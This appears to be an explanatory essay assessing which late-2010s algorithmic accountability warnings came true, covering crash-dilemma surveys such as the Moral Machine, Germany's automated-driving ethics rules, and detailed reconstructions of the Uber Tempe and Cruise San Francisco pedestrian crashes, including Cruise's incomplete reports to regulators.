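# Which algorithmic accountability worries from the late 2010s came true

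## The worries of 2015 to 2018 and how to judge them

Algorithmic accountability is the demand that those who build or use automated decision systems explain them, answer for them and repair the harm they do. It became a field of research and a political cause during the 2010s, as courts, employers, welfare offices and social media companies used computers for more of their sorting and ranking. Enough time has passed to check the predictions that researchers, journalists and lawmakers made between about 2015 and 2018. They warned that driverless cars would have to choose whom to kill, that software would score black defendants unfairly, that personalised feeds would keep people from seeing opinions other than their own, and that nobody would be liable for the damage.

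### What people meant by an algorithm

The word "algorithm" covered nearly any procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision. Nick Diakopoulos, then a fellow at Columbia University's journalism school, defined it in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) as a series of steps for solving a problem or reaching a defined outcome, which includes long division and dinner recipes. A programmer can write the steps by hand, as in "Put every student with a grade average above 3.5 on the honour roll." Alternatively, the programmer can collect thousands of examples that people have already sorted into groups, and a machine-learning program works out a dividing line from them. If the people who sorted the examples were prejudiced, the dividing line will probably reflect their prejudice, even though nobody wrote it down as a rule.

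Some of the cases that alarmed people had little to do with machine learning. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) listed one of them among that year's AI scandals. US immigration officials had changed their own risk-assessment software, and it then recommended "detain" for every immigrant in custody. Software that gives the same recommendation for everyone doesn't need machine learning. The press tended to overlook the officials in such stories. Barn (2019), in *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns*, found that mainstream media articles described algorithms as powerful, autonomous actors.

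### How the field formed

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum anticipated much of the later argument about who should be liable for automated mistakes. She named four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits for machine learning. So many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to be at fault ("many hands"). Developers treat bugs as inevitable. Users blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. And software companies keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them in their terms of service.

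It took another fifteen years or so for a community to form around such questions. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund and then an advertising start-up, left the start-up in 2011 to study harmful models. She recalled on her blog, in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that as far as she knew nobody else was thinking about the subject. By December 2013 Columbia's journalism school was holding a panel on how reporters could investigate such systems, announced in her post *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (mathbabe, 2013). A year later a one-day workshop met in Montreal alongside a large machine-learning conference. Its founding statement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, drew on a White House review of "big data", which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate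 even unintentionally. The workshop grew into a separate conference, now called ACM FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people, including lawyers, policymakers and computer scientists.

Two books took the subject to general readers. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, argued that Silicon Valley and Wall Street firms hid self-serving conduct inside secret code, and that forcing them to disclose it was only a first step. O'Neil (2016), in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, opened with Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C. Her principal and her pupils' parents praised her, but half of her evaluation came from a "value-added" model, which estimated each teacher's contribution from pupils' test scores, and her score was dismal. In 2011 the district fired her along with 205 others. She suspected that teachers at her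 pupils' previous school had corrected their test papers, inflating their earlier scores so that they appeared to go backwards in her class. A district official later conceded that the pattern of erasures on the tests was "suggestive", but maintained that the district had treated her fairly.

In a 2016 review, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted ethical concerns about algorithms into six kinds. Three concern the evidence behind a decision, which may be inconclusive, impossible to inspect, or based on poor data. Two concern effects, namely unfair outcomes and gradual changes in how people understand the world. The last is traceability, the difficulty of finding out who or what caused a harm. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. Its reports from 2016 onward turned such concerns into demands on governments and companies.

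The European Union put a version of the demand into law in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has wide exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. It also doesn't cover decisions in which an official takes a real part, because those are not "solely" automated. The article still stands in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with four articles of its own, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

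### Six warnings

The best-known warning concerned the crash dilemma, in which a driverless car cannot avoid a collision and its programming determines whom it hits. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) conceded that such scenarios looked unlikely, but argued that even rare events were "bound to occur with millions of AVs on the road". They added that programmers would need a rule for these cases even if none ever arose. Their surveys, and the much larger online Moral Machine that followed, made the dilemma the standard example of machine ethics for several years.

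In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which said of software used in courts to predict future criminals that "it's biased against blacks." The software was COMPAS, a commercial program that produces risk scores, numbers that estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, had raised the worry before there were statistics to support it. *Machine Bias* reported that he warned in 2014 that such scores might be injecting bias into the courts.

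The first worry about online persuasion was what the activist Eli Pariser had called the filter bubble, in which personalised ranking shows people mainly what they already agree with. In Columbia Journalism Review in 2014, Diakopoulos summarised the thesis that such filtering amplifies people's biases and stunts the growth of diverse and healthy perspectives. The second worry, targeted persuasion, followed the Cambridge Analytica affair. Whittaker and colleagues wrote in December 2018 that a political consultancy had "sought to" manipulate national elections in the US and the UK with social media data and targeted advertising. Their wording describes an attempt and leaves open whether it changed any votes.

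The same report warned that face recognition would reinforce "skewed and potentially discriminatory practices" in policing, schools and hiring. By then, researchers had shown that many of these systems were worse at identifying minorities' faces. A wrong match in a police search can put the wrong person under suspicion.

The general charge against automated government decisions came from O'Neil, who wrote in 2016 that the verdicts of these models were "beyond dispute or appeal", even when wrong. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues cited a British voice-recognition system, meant to detect immigration fraud, that had led to thousands of mistaken visa cancellations and to deportations. Unlike the crash dilemma, this warning described harm already under way and predicted more of it.

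The sixth worry was missing liability. The AI Now report held that when harm occurs, "it is often unclear where or with whom the responsibility lies", which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Not everyone in the field accepted that the gap was real. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for software developers that came out of the fairness workshops, states that a human is always ultimately responsible and that "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. The two positions are compatible if the report describes what happens in practice and the guide describes what ought to happen.

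### Four questions and three verdicts

A fair check on any of these worries asks whether the harm occurred, how large it was, whether it came about as predicted, and whether it would have happened without the system.

Size is harder to judge than it looks, because what matters is how many decisions were wrong. Washington fired 206 teachers in 2011, about 5% of its teaching staff, but it is not known how many of those decisions were wrong.

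The fourth question comes from O'Neil, who proposed in a 2016 interview with the Los Angeles Times to audit an algorithm in its setting and then compare that setting with the same one without the algorithm. She said a particular risk score could turn out to be racist and still be better than the status quo. The comparison sometimes favors the algorithm. Diakopoulos reported that when New York City began to rank buildings by predicted danger, the share of fire-code inspections that ended in an order to leave an unsafe dwelling rose from 13% to 70%.

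The answers lead to three possible verdicts. A worry is *borne out* if the harm occurred at a scale that matters and in roughly the way predicted. It is *borne out by another route* if the harm occurred through a different cause from the one named at the time. It is *misframed* if its subject was real but later events showed that it focused on the wrong question. Some worries fit none of these verdicts, either because good studies found little of the harm or because nobody looked for it. Those two situations are very different, so it is worth stating which one applies each time.

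An invented case shows how this works. In 2016 a patients' group warns that a hospital's new scheduling software will push poor patients down the waiting list, because it has learned from old records that they miss more appointments. Four years later an auditor finds that 600 of the hospital's 20,000 poor patients, or 3%, waited more than six months for treatment, against 1% of better-off patients. The harm occurred, and it was large for one hospital. But the learned score had moved hardly anyone down the list. The software offered free slots through a phone app, and patients without a smartphone missed them. At a similar hospital nearby, which still books by telephone, 2% of poor patients waited that long. At that rate, 400 of the 600 would have waited anyway, so the software caused about 200 of the long waits, if the two hospitals are well matched. The worry was therefore borne out by another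 route, at a third of the size the auditor's count suggests. It would count as misframed if the group had instead spent 2016 asking whether the software should give the last free slot to a young mother or an old man, and the hospital had never run down to its last slot.

O'Neil's comparison leads to a more radical question, which Pasquale took up in 2019 in the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*. He argued that the first wave of critics wanted to improve existing systems, while the second asked whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. The difference is clearest with face recognition. When a system often fails on minority faces, first-wave critics want it to work equally well on everyone. Second-wave critics reply that if the police use the system to oppress people, making it more accurate will help them do so.

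### Ways to misjudge a warning

Some warnings are worded so that no later event could refute them. According to the published summary of Pasquale's book, hidden algorithms "can" ruin reputations or even devastate an economy, which means only that such harm is possible. Bonnefon and colleagues' warning is somewhat easier to test because someone can check whether there are "millions of AVs on the road", but they gave no figure for how many dilemmas to expect once there are.

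Warnings that prevent the harm they describe are harder to judge. Suppose the hospital had taken the patients' group seriously, tested its software on poor patients before launch, and fixed the trouble it found with the app. The long waits would never have appeared, and anyone who counted only outcomes would have called the group alarmist. But a forecaster whose prediction was wrong can also claim that the warning prevented the harm. Telling these cases apart requires evidence that somebody made a decision after the warning and before the harm was due, and ideally a comparison with a similar place that ignored the warning. If the places that changed nothing also came to no harm, the warning was wrong.

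Real cases seldom come with such clear evidence. LPE Project's essay credits public outrage with the Australian government's partial retreat from "robodebt", its automated pursuit of welfare debts. But people had already received the demands by then, so the retreat cut short a harm that was already on record. The essay also credits second-wave critics with slowing the spread of AI and robotics, but gives no case or count to support this. The claim may well be true, but nobody can score a claim of this kind.

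A warning can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. O'Neil complained in the Los Angeles Times interview that election polls keep people at home once they believe their candidate is sure to win. Bonnefon and colleagues saw a similar danger with self-driving cars. If regulators responded by requiring the cars to minimise deaths even when that meant sacrificing the passenger, buyers might stay away, and the delay in adopting a safer technology could cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

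An absence of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety wherever the people in charge had no reason to keep records. Once Washington had fired its low-scoring teachers, it had no way to learn whether they had been any good, and an employer who rejects applicants with poor credit never finds out which of them would have done the job well. O'Neil thought that many organisations preferred not to know; when she started a business to audit algorithms in 2016, she had no clients. Even when someone does record a harm, the result can be hard to reproduce. At the Montreal workshop, Michael Tschantz described an experiment with fake web users, identical except for sex, in which Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for help in getting jobs that paid over $200,000. As mathbabe noted, Google changes its system constantly, and the same test an hour later might have come out differently.

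The last trap is judging the critics by the cases everyone remembers, which are a poor sample of what the field feared. This is partly a result of a sensible tactic. Participants at that workshop decided that they needed cherry-picked examples of their own to counter the ones they saw in congressional hearings, since people respond to stories about innocent victims. The 2018 AI Now report also attacked software that claims to read emotions from faces, and cited leaked documents about "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment advice from IBM's Watson system. Few people now bring up either when they ask whether the critics were right. Almost everyone remembers the crash dilemma, however, and Bonnefon and colleagues partly expected this. They wrote that such crashes might be exceedingly rare, but that their emotional pull would probably give them disproportionate weight in public and government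 decisions about driverless cars.

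## Surveys about whom a driverless car should spare

The crash dilemma is adapted from the trolley problem, which moral philosophers had argued over since Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967. In its usual form, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Many people think the bystander may pull the switch. In another version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. One person still dies in place of five, but many of those who would pull the switch think it wrong to push. To find out what explains the difference, philosophers alter one detail at a time, such as dropping the man through a trapdoor so that nobody has to touch him.

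Writers replaced the tram with a driverless car and the bystander with its software. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a typical version, in which a child runs into the road near the mouth of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. Foot's tram was a tool for finding moral principles, and nobody expected to face its dilemma in real life. But the philosopher Patrick Lin turned the dilemma into a prediction when he wrote in 2015 that it "may now occur in the real world" (quoted in Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*).

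### What people approve of and what they would buy

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents, each with 182 to 451 participants. They recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how programmers should set up such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. They were less confident that programmers would do this. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian.

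The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. In the third survey, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two types of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save a larger number of pedestrians. In the fourth, people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying.

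Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to let others drive the self-sacrificing cars. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, but participants disliked that too. In the last survey, their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties.

The samples were small and didn't represent the country, but the gap between approval and willingness to buy was wide, and it appeared when the question was asked in different ways. The buying figures are still a weak forecast of sales, because nobody could buy such a car in 2015 and people answered just after imagining a crash that killed them and a relative. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the very start of a public issue and might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018)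 likewise advised against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which might not reflect the real situation.

The survey findings got a rough test at the 2016 Paris motor show, when Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. The statement caused an outcry, although the buying figures suggested that customers would welcome it. Von Hugo retracted it, saying that it had been taken out of context. Nyholm suggests that von Hugo may have had buyers in mind and failed to predict how everyone else would react. The surveys had found both attitudes in the same people, who wanted protection as passengers and restraint from other people's cars.

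### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers and several colleagues then built a website, the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported that more than 2.3 million people took part, in ten languages, and that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each user saw 13 drawings of unavoidable crashes, each with two possible outcomes, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In each outcome the car killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The 20 characters included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One drawing was entirely random. The other 12 came from about 26 million possibilities and tested six contrasts, twice each: male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, human or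 pet, and more lives or fewer. The program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This variation let the researchers estimate separately how much weight users gave each feature.

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Since one group always dies, this means users spared the young about 75% of the time when choosing between the two. Users also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

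Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. It had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

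Users chose to take part, so the sample isn't representative of any country. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the results fit what other researchers know about cultures. The closer a country is to the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its users answered like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). This is decent evidence that the differences between countries are real, but much weaker evidence about the absolute numbers, since people who play an online game about driverless cars may differ from their neighbours in much the same way everywhere.

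### The German rules

Germany already had an official answer by the time these results came out. Its transport minister had appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio as chair. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. The government adopted an action plan to implement them that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

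Rule 9 prohibits a car's software from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. This rules out favoring the young, which was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues noted the conflict and predicted a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children.

The commission was less settled on whether the number of victims should count. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The reasoning resembles the case for vaccination. Before anyone knows who the victims will be, a program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. Most members of the public would probably go further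 and let a car kill one person to save several. The commission refused to allow this, in line with a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The members could not fully agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved, and they asked for more research.

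Under the commission's rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, with better brakes and sensors and a defensive style of driving. Rule 8 states that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission also observed that no existing car had the information needed for such a choice. So if no manufacturer ever ranks pedestrians by age, rule 9 may deserve little of the credit.

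### Is the dilemma realistic?

Critics also pointed out that players of the Moral Machine knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. Goodall writes that a car has to work with probabilities instead. Its software might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the next lane is clear. Even after a collision begins, the outcome depends on facts that the sensors can't supply, such as whether a passenger is drunk, since drunk passengers are twice as likely to die as sober ones.

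The machine-learning researchers Sylvester and Raff raised this objection in *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018). They argued that even a perfect solution to the dilemma would be of little use, because a car would have to rely on guesses about people's ages and chances of survival, each with its own error rate. Even recognising a person can be hard. LaCroix recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 kept switching between "vehicle", "person" and "other object".

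Real emergencies also offer more than two options. The car at the tunnel could brake while swerving as far as the wall allows, which might spare the child if the child moves too. According to Nyholm, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall went further in 2019, arguing that if a car is in working order and something is inside its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Nyholm also summarizes a 2018 argument by Johannes Himmelreich that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it.

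The remaining case is a faulty car, and the example drawing that Awad and colleagues published shows one whose brakes have suddenly failed. Sylvester and Raff replied that a car with a mechanical fault may be unable to carry out whatever its software selects. Their reply doesn't fully rule out the dilemma, since a car can lose its brakes and still steer. But the dilemma could then arise in very few situations, because the car would have to be too damaged to stop but still able to identify everyone in its path and steer precisely between them.

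Sylvester and Raff also asked why anyone should hold cars to this standard when driving examiners don't test learners on ethics and drivers in an emergency react on instinct. They reasoned that if driverless cars cut road deaths by 90%, dilemmas would also fall by 90%, so delaying the cars until someone solved the dilemmas would lead to more deaths. Their figure for deaths was an industry projection, and they assumed that dilemmas would fall by the same proportion.

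### From what people prefer to what is right

Even if such dilemmas happened every day, the fact that most people prefer an outcome wouldn't make it right. Edmond Awad has said that the project was meant only to describe people's preferences. But LaCroix points out that Awad and two co-authors also helped to propose a system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating the public's votes. If engineers then grade a car's software by how well it matches the votes, they are measuring its agreement with average opinion, not whether its decisions are ethical. Because respondents preferred to spare executives over homeless people, a program that treated the two alike would get a lower score.

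Awad and colleagues offered a partial defence, writing that public preferences need not be the main authority on policy, but that people won't buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the rules repugnant. A survey is a sensible way to start investigating what the public will accept, but this argument doesn't support automating the votes.

### Moving over for a cyclist

Goodall agreed with much of the criticism but thought many critics were wrong to conclude that driverless cars raise no ethical problems worth studying. Ordinary driving distributes risk all the time. One patent he discusses describes a car that, when it is between a large truck and a small car on a motorway, keeps closer to the small car to reduce the expected harm. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes without having been consulted.

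An example with invented numbers shows how the choice arises. A driverless car is overtaking a cyclist on its right, with a truck in the lane on its left, and has 2.2 metres of free space to divide between the two. One in ten collisions with the cyclist kills the cyclist, and one in twenty collisions with the truck kills the car's passenger. A fleet of these cars makes 100 million such passes a year.

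| Gap to cyclist | Gap to truck | Cyclist collisions per million passes | Truck collisions per million passes | Cyclist deaths a year | Passenger deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 20 | 1 | 200 | 5 |
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 8 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 1.6 m | 0.6 m | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

More than 99.99% of passes end without a collision, whichever row the programmers pick. No car ever selects a victim, but the choice of row still determines who dies over the year. A company that puts its passengers first will pick the top row, and one that wants the fewest deaths will pick the middle one. The bottom row is best for cyclists. Moving from the bottom row to the middle saves 50 lives overall, but 30 more cyclists die, and cyclists get nothing in return. Goodall calls this a weakness of ordinary risk management, which adds up the harm regardless of who benefits from the risk.

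The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the truck has gone, an option left out of a game with only two outcomes, both fatal. If waiting takes ten seconds, the fleet loses about 278,000 hours a year. Goodall quotes US government values of $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time and $9.4 million for preventing a death. At those values, the delay would cost about $3.7 million and the 100 deaths in the middle row $940 million. Even if waiting led to ten fatal rear-end crashes a year, it would still be by far the best choice on these numbers.

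Somebody still has to decide how much risk a car should take to avoid delay. Himmelreich thought people would disagree too much for ethical theory to settle such matters, and wanted a political decision. The Moral Machine's creators acknowledged that cases in which harm is merely possible are "more common" and that cars would have to divide up the risk there too. The game they then built was about cases in which harm is certain.

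### The case for keeping the comparison

The philosopher Geoff Keeling has defended crash dilemmas as idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, which describes no actual gas exactly. On this view, even unlikely dilemmas are useful because they help people work out their priorities. Goodall uses extreme cases in a similar way. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. A program that always minimises harm would hit the rider with the helmet, punishing that rider for taking more care. Anyone who finds this unfair has found a flaw in the rule, and the same flaw could affect how much room cars give motorcyclists in everyday traffic.

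In an early co-written paper, Nyholm was sceptical of the comparison with trolleys, but now defends it as one method among several. Real crashes involve uncertainty, legal responsibility and people who are partly to blame for their own danger, all of which the standard trolley cases leave out. Nyholm argues that the comparison is still useful because listing these differences shows what matters about real crashes. This is true, but almost any bad comparison becomes instructive once somebody explains what is wrong with it, and the argument doesn't show that the dilemma deserved most of the public's attention.

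### What the answers could predict

A survey can support a forecast about public reactions, provided that someone later checks the forecast against what people do. The forecast that buyers would shun self-sacrificing cars can be tested only if such a car is on sale, and it is less informative about people who just hail a driverless taxi. The predicted backlash can be tested only after a crash in which a car's programming sacrificed a child. Attitudes may also have changed by then, as Awad and colleagues expected they might once there were real victims with names.

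The surveys could not show how often the dilemma would occur, however many people answered. That frequency is the main thing to know when judging whether the feared harm came about. Awad and colleagues took up the earlier argument that cars need a rule however rare the cases are, which made the frequency seem unimportant. They also called it extremely hard to estimate even for human drivers, because drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. Driverless cars should make this easier. Goodall pointed out that after a crash or a near miss, investigators could ask for the car's risk calculations and trace why it behaved as it did. The German commission wanted a public agency to do such work systematically.

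## What crash records of driverless cars show

Two crashes have left records detailed enough to trace what a driverless car's software did to within a fraction of a second. In 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a robotaxi severely injured another pedestrian in San Francisco. These records can't show how often such crashes happen, so researchers study that using the hundreds of mostly minor crashes that companies have had to report to the US government since 2021.

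### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The car was travelling at 44 mph and had ample room to stop when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

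| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
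| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no track showing that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. LaCroix's account lists "person" among the labels, but the NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

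The software had correctly predicted a collision by 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held back the brakes for another second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the human operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded. Uber had also capped automatic braking at about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. If braking at the cap couldn't prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard, even to make the impact less severe.

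The car was then about 73 feet from Herzberg. It would have needed about 68 feet to stop at full braking, by a simple calculation that ignores brake lag. Even late emergency braking would therefore have made the collision much slower.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

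That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause. Prosecutors later charged her. Uber rarely checked the video of its operators at work, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one, as Fortune (2019) reported.

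Neither the software nor the operator had to choose between harming Herzberg and harming someone else. The nearest thing to an ethical choice was Uber's decision to delay braking, which spared people in and behind the car from needless hard stops but increased the risk to anyone in front of it. Goodall wanted engineers to examine this kind of trade-off. Uber revised the software without needing a rule about whom to sacrifice, and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

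### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was involved in a crash in San Francisco. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University reconstructed what happened in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), using two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

The robotaxi had tracked a pedestrian for about half a minute when she stepped into a crosswalk against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. While she crossed its lane, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The robotaxi shifted to the right within its lane, possibly to give her more room. The paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman led to a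 collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver fled.

The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at that instant would have avoided hitting her. But the software had lost track of her, and the car sped up slightly for another half-second. The software then detected "occupied space", classified it as a possible pedestrian and sent a braking command, which slowed the car by no more than 0.5 mph before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

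A twentieth of a second later the car set off again. The software had misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car dragged the woman 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until her body made a wheel spin and the software stopped the car because of the apparent fault. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

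This was not a crash dilemma either, because only one person was in danger from the robotaxi, and braking sooner and then staying where it was would have spared her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that the robotaxi may have pulled over hastily because officials and the public had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking the streets. The investigators' redacted report doesn't confirm this. If Koopman is right, Cruise had reduced a nuisance to traffic by accepting a small risk to anybody under the car.

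### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman beneath it. By the end of the morning more than 100 employees knew, according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise. Company leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the crash. They showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging and decided not to change their press statement.

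Cruise planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". In briefings with the city mayor's office, the federal road safety agency and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a poor internet connection apparently made the video freeze or go black, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City police and fire officials, who saw the video without interruption that afternoon, noticed the dragging at once and asked about it, but the city had no power over robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

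Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it owed the federal agency within a day, and out of another after ten days. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office) reports that the company was criminally charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility, was fined $500,000 and entered an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if it breaks the terms within three years.

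Cruise had earlier publicised a milder finding by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That finding is technically compatible with Cruise's admission, because it concerned the spoken briefings and the charge concerned the written report. But the admission should count for more, because Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted.

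### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

Crash statistics for driverless cars rely on the same kind of company report that Cruise falsified. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a study of these statistics, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 involving "Level 4" vehicles, which can drive without human supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. Most systems that ordinary buyers can get are Level 2, meaning the car steers and brakes but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) warns that this monotonous supervision, much the same job that Uber's operator had in Tempe, wears down people's attention.

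The companies had filed 1,692 reports, but many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped 239 in which the car was off the public road, a human was driving, or the event was too minor to count as a crash, such as a parking gate arm touching a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, because people report only about half of their crashes, while robotaxi companies had to report even scrapes. The researchers answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups.

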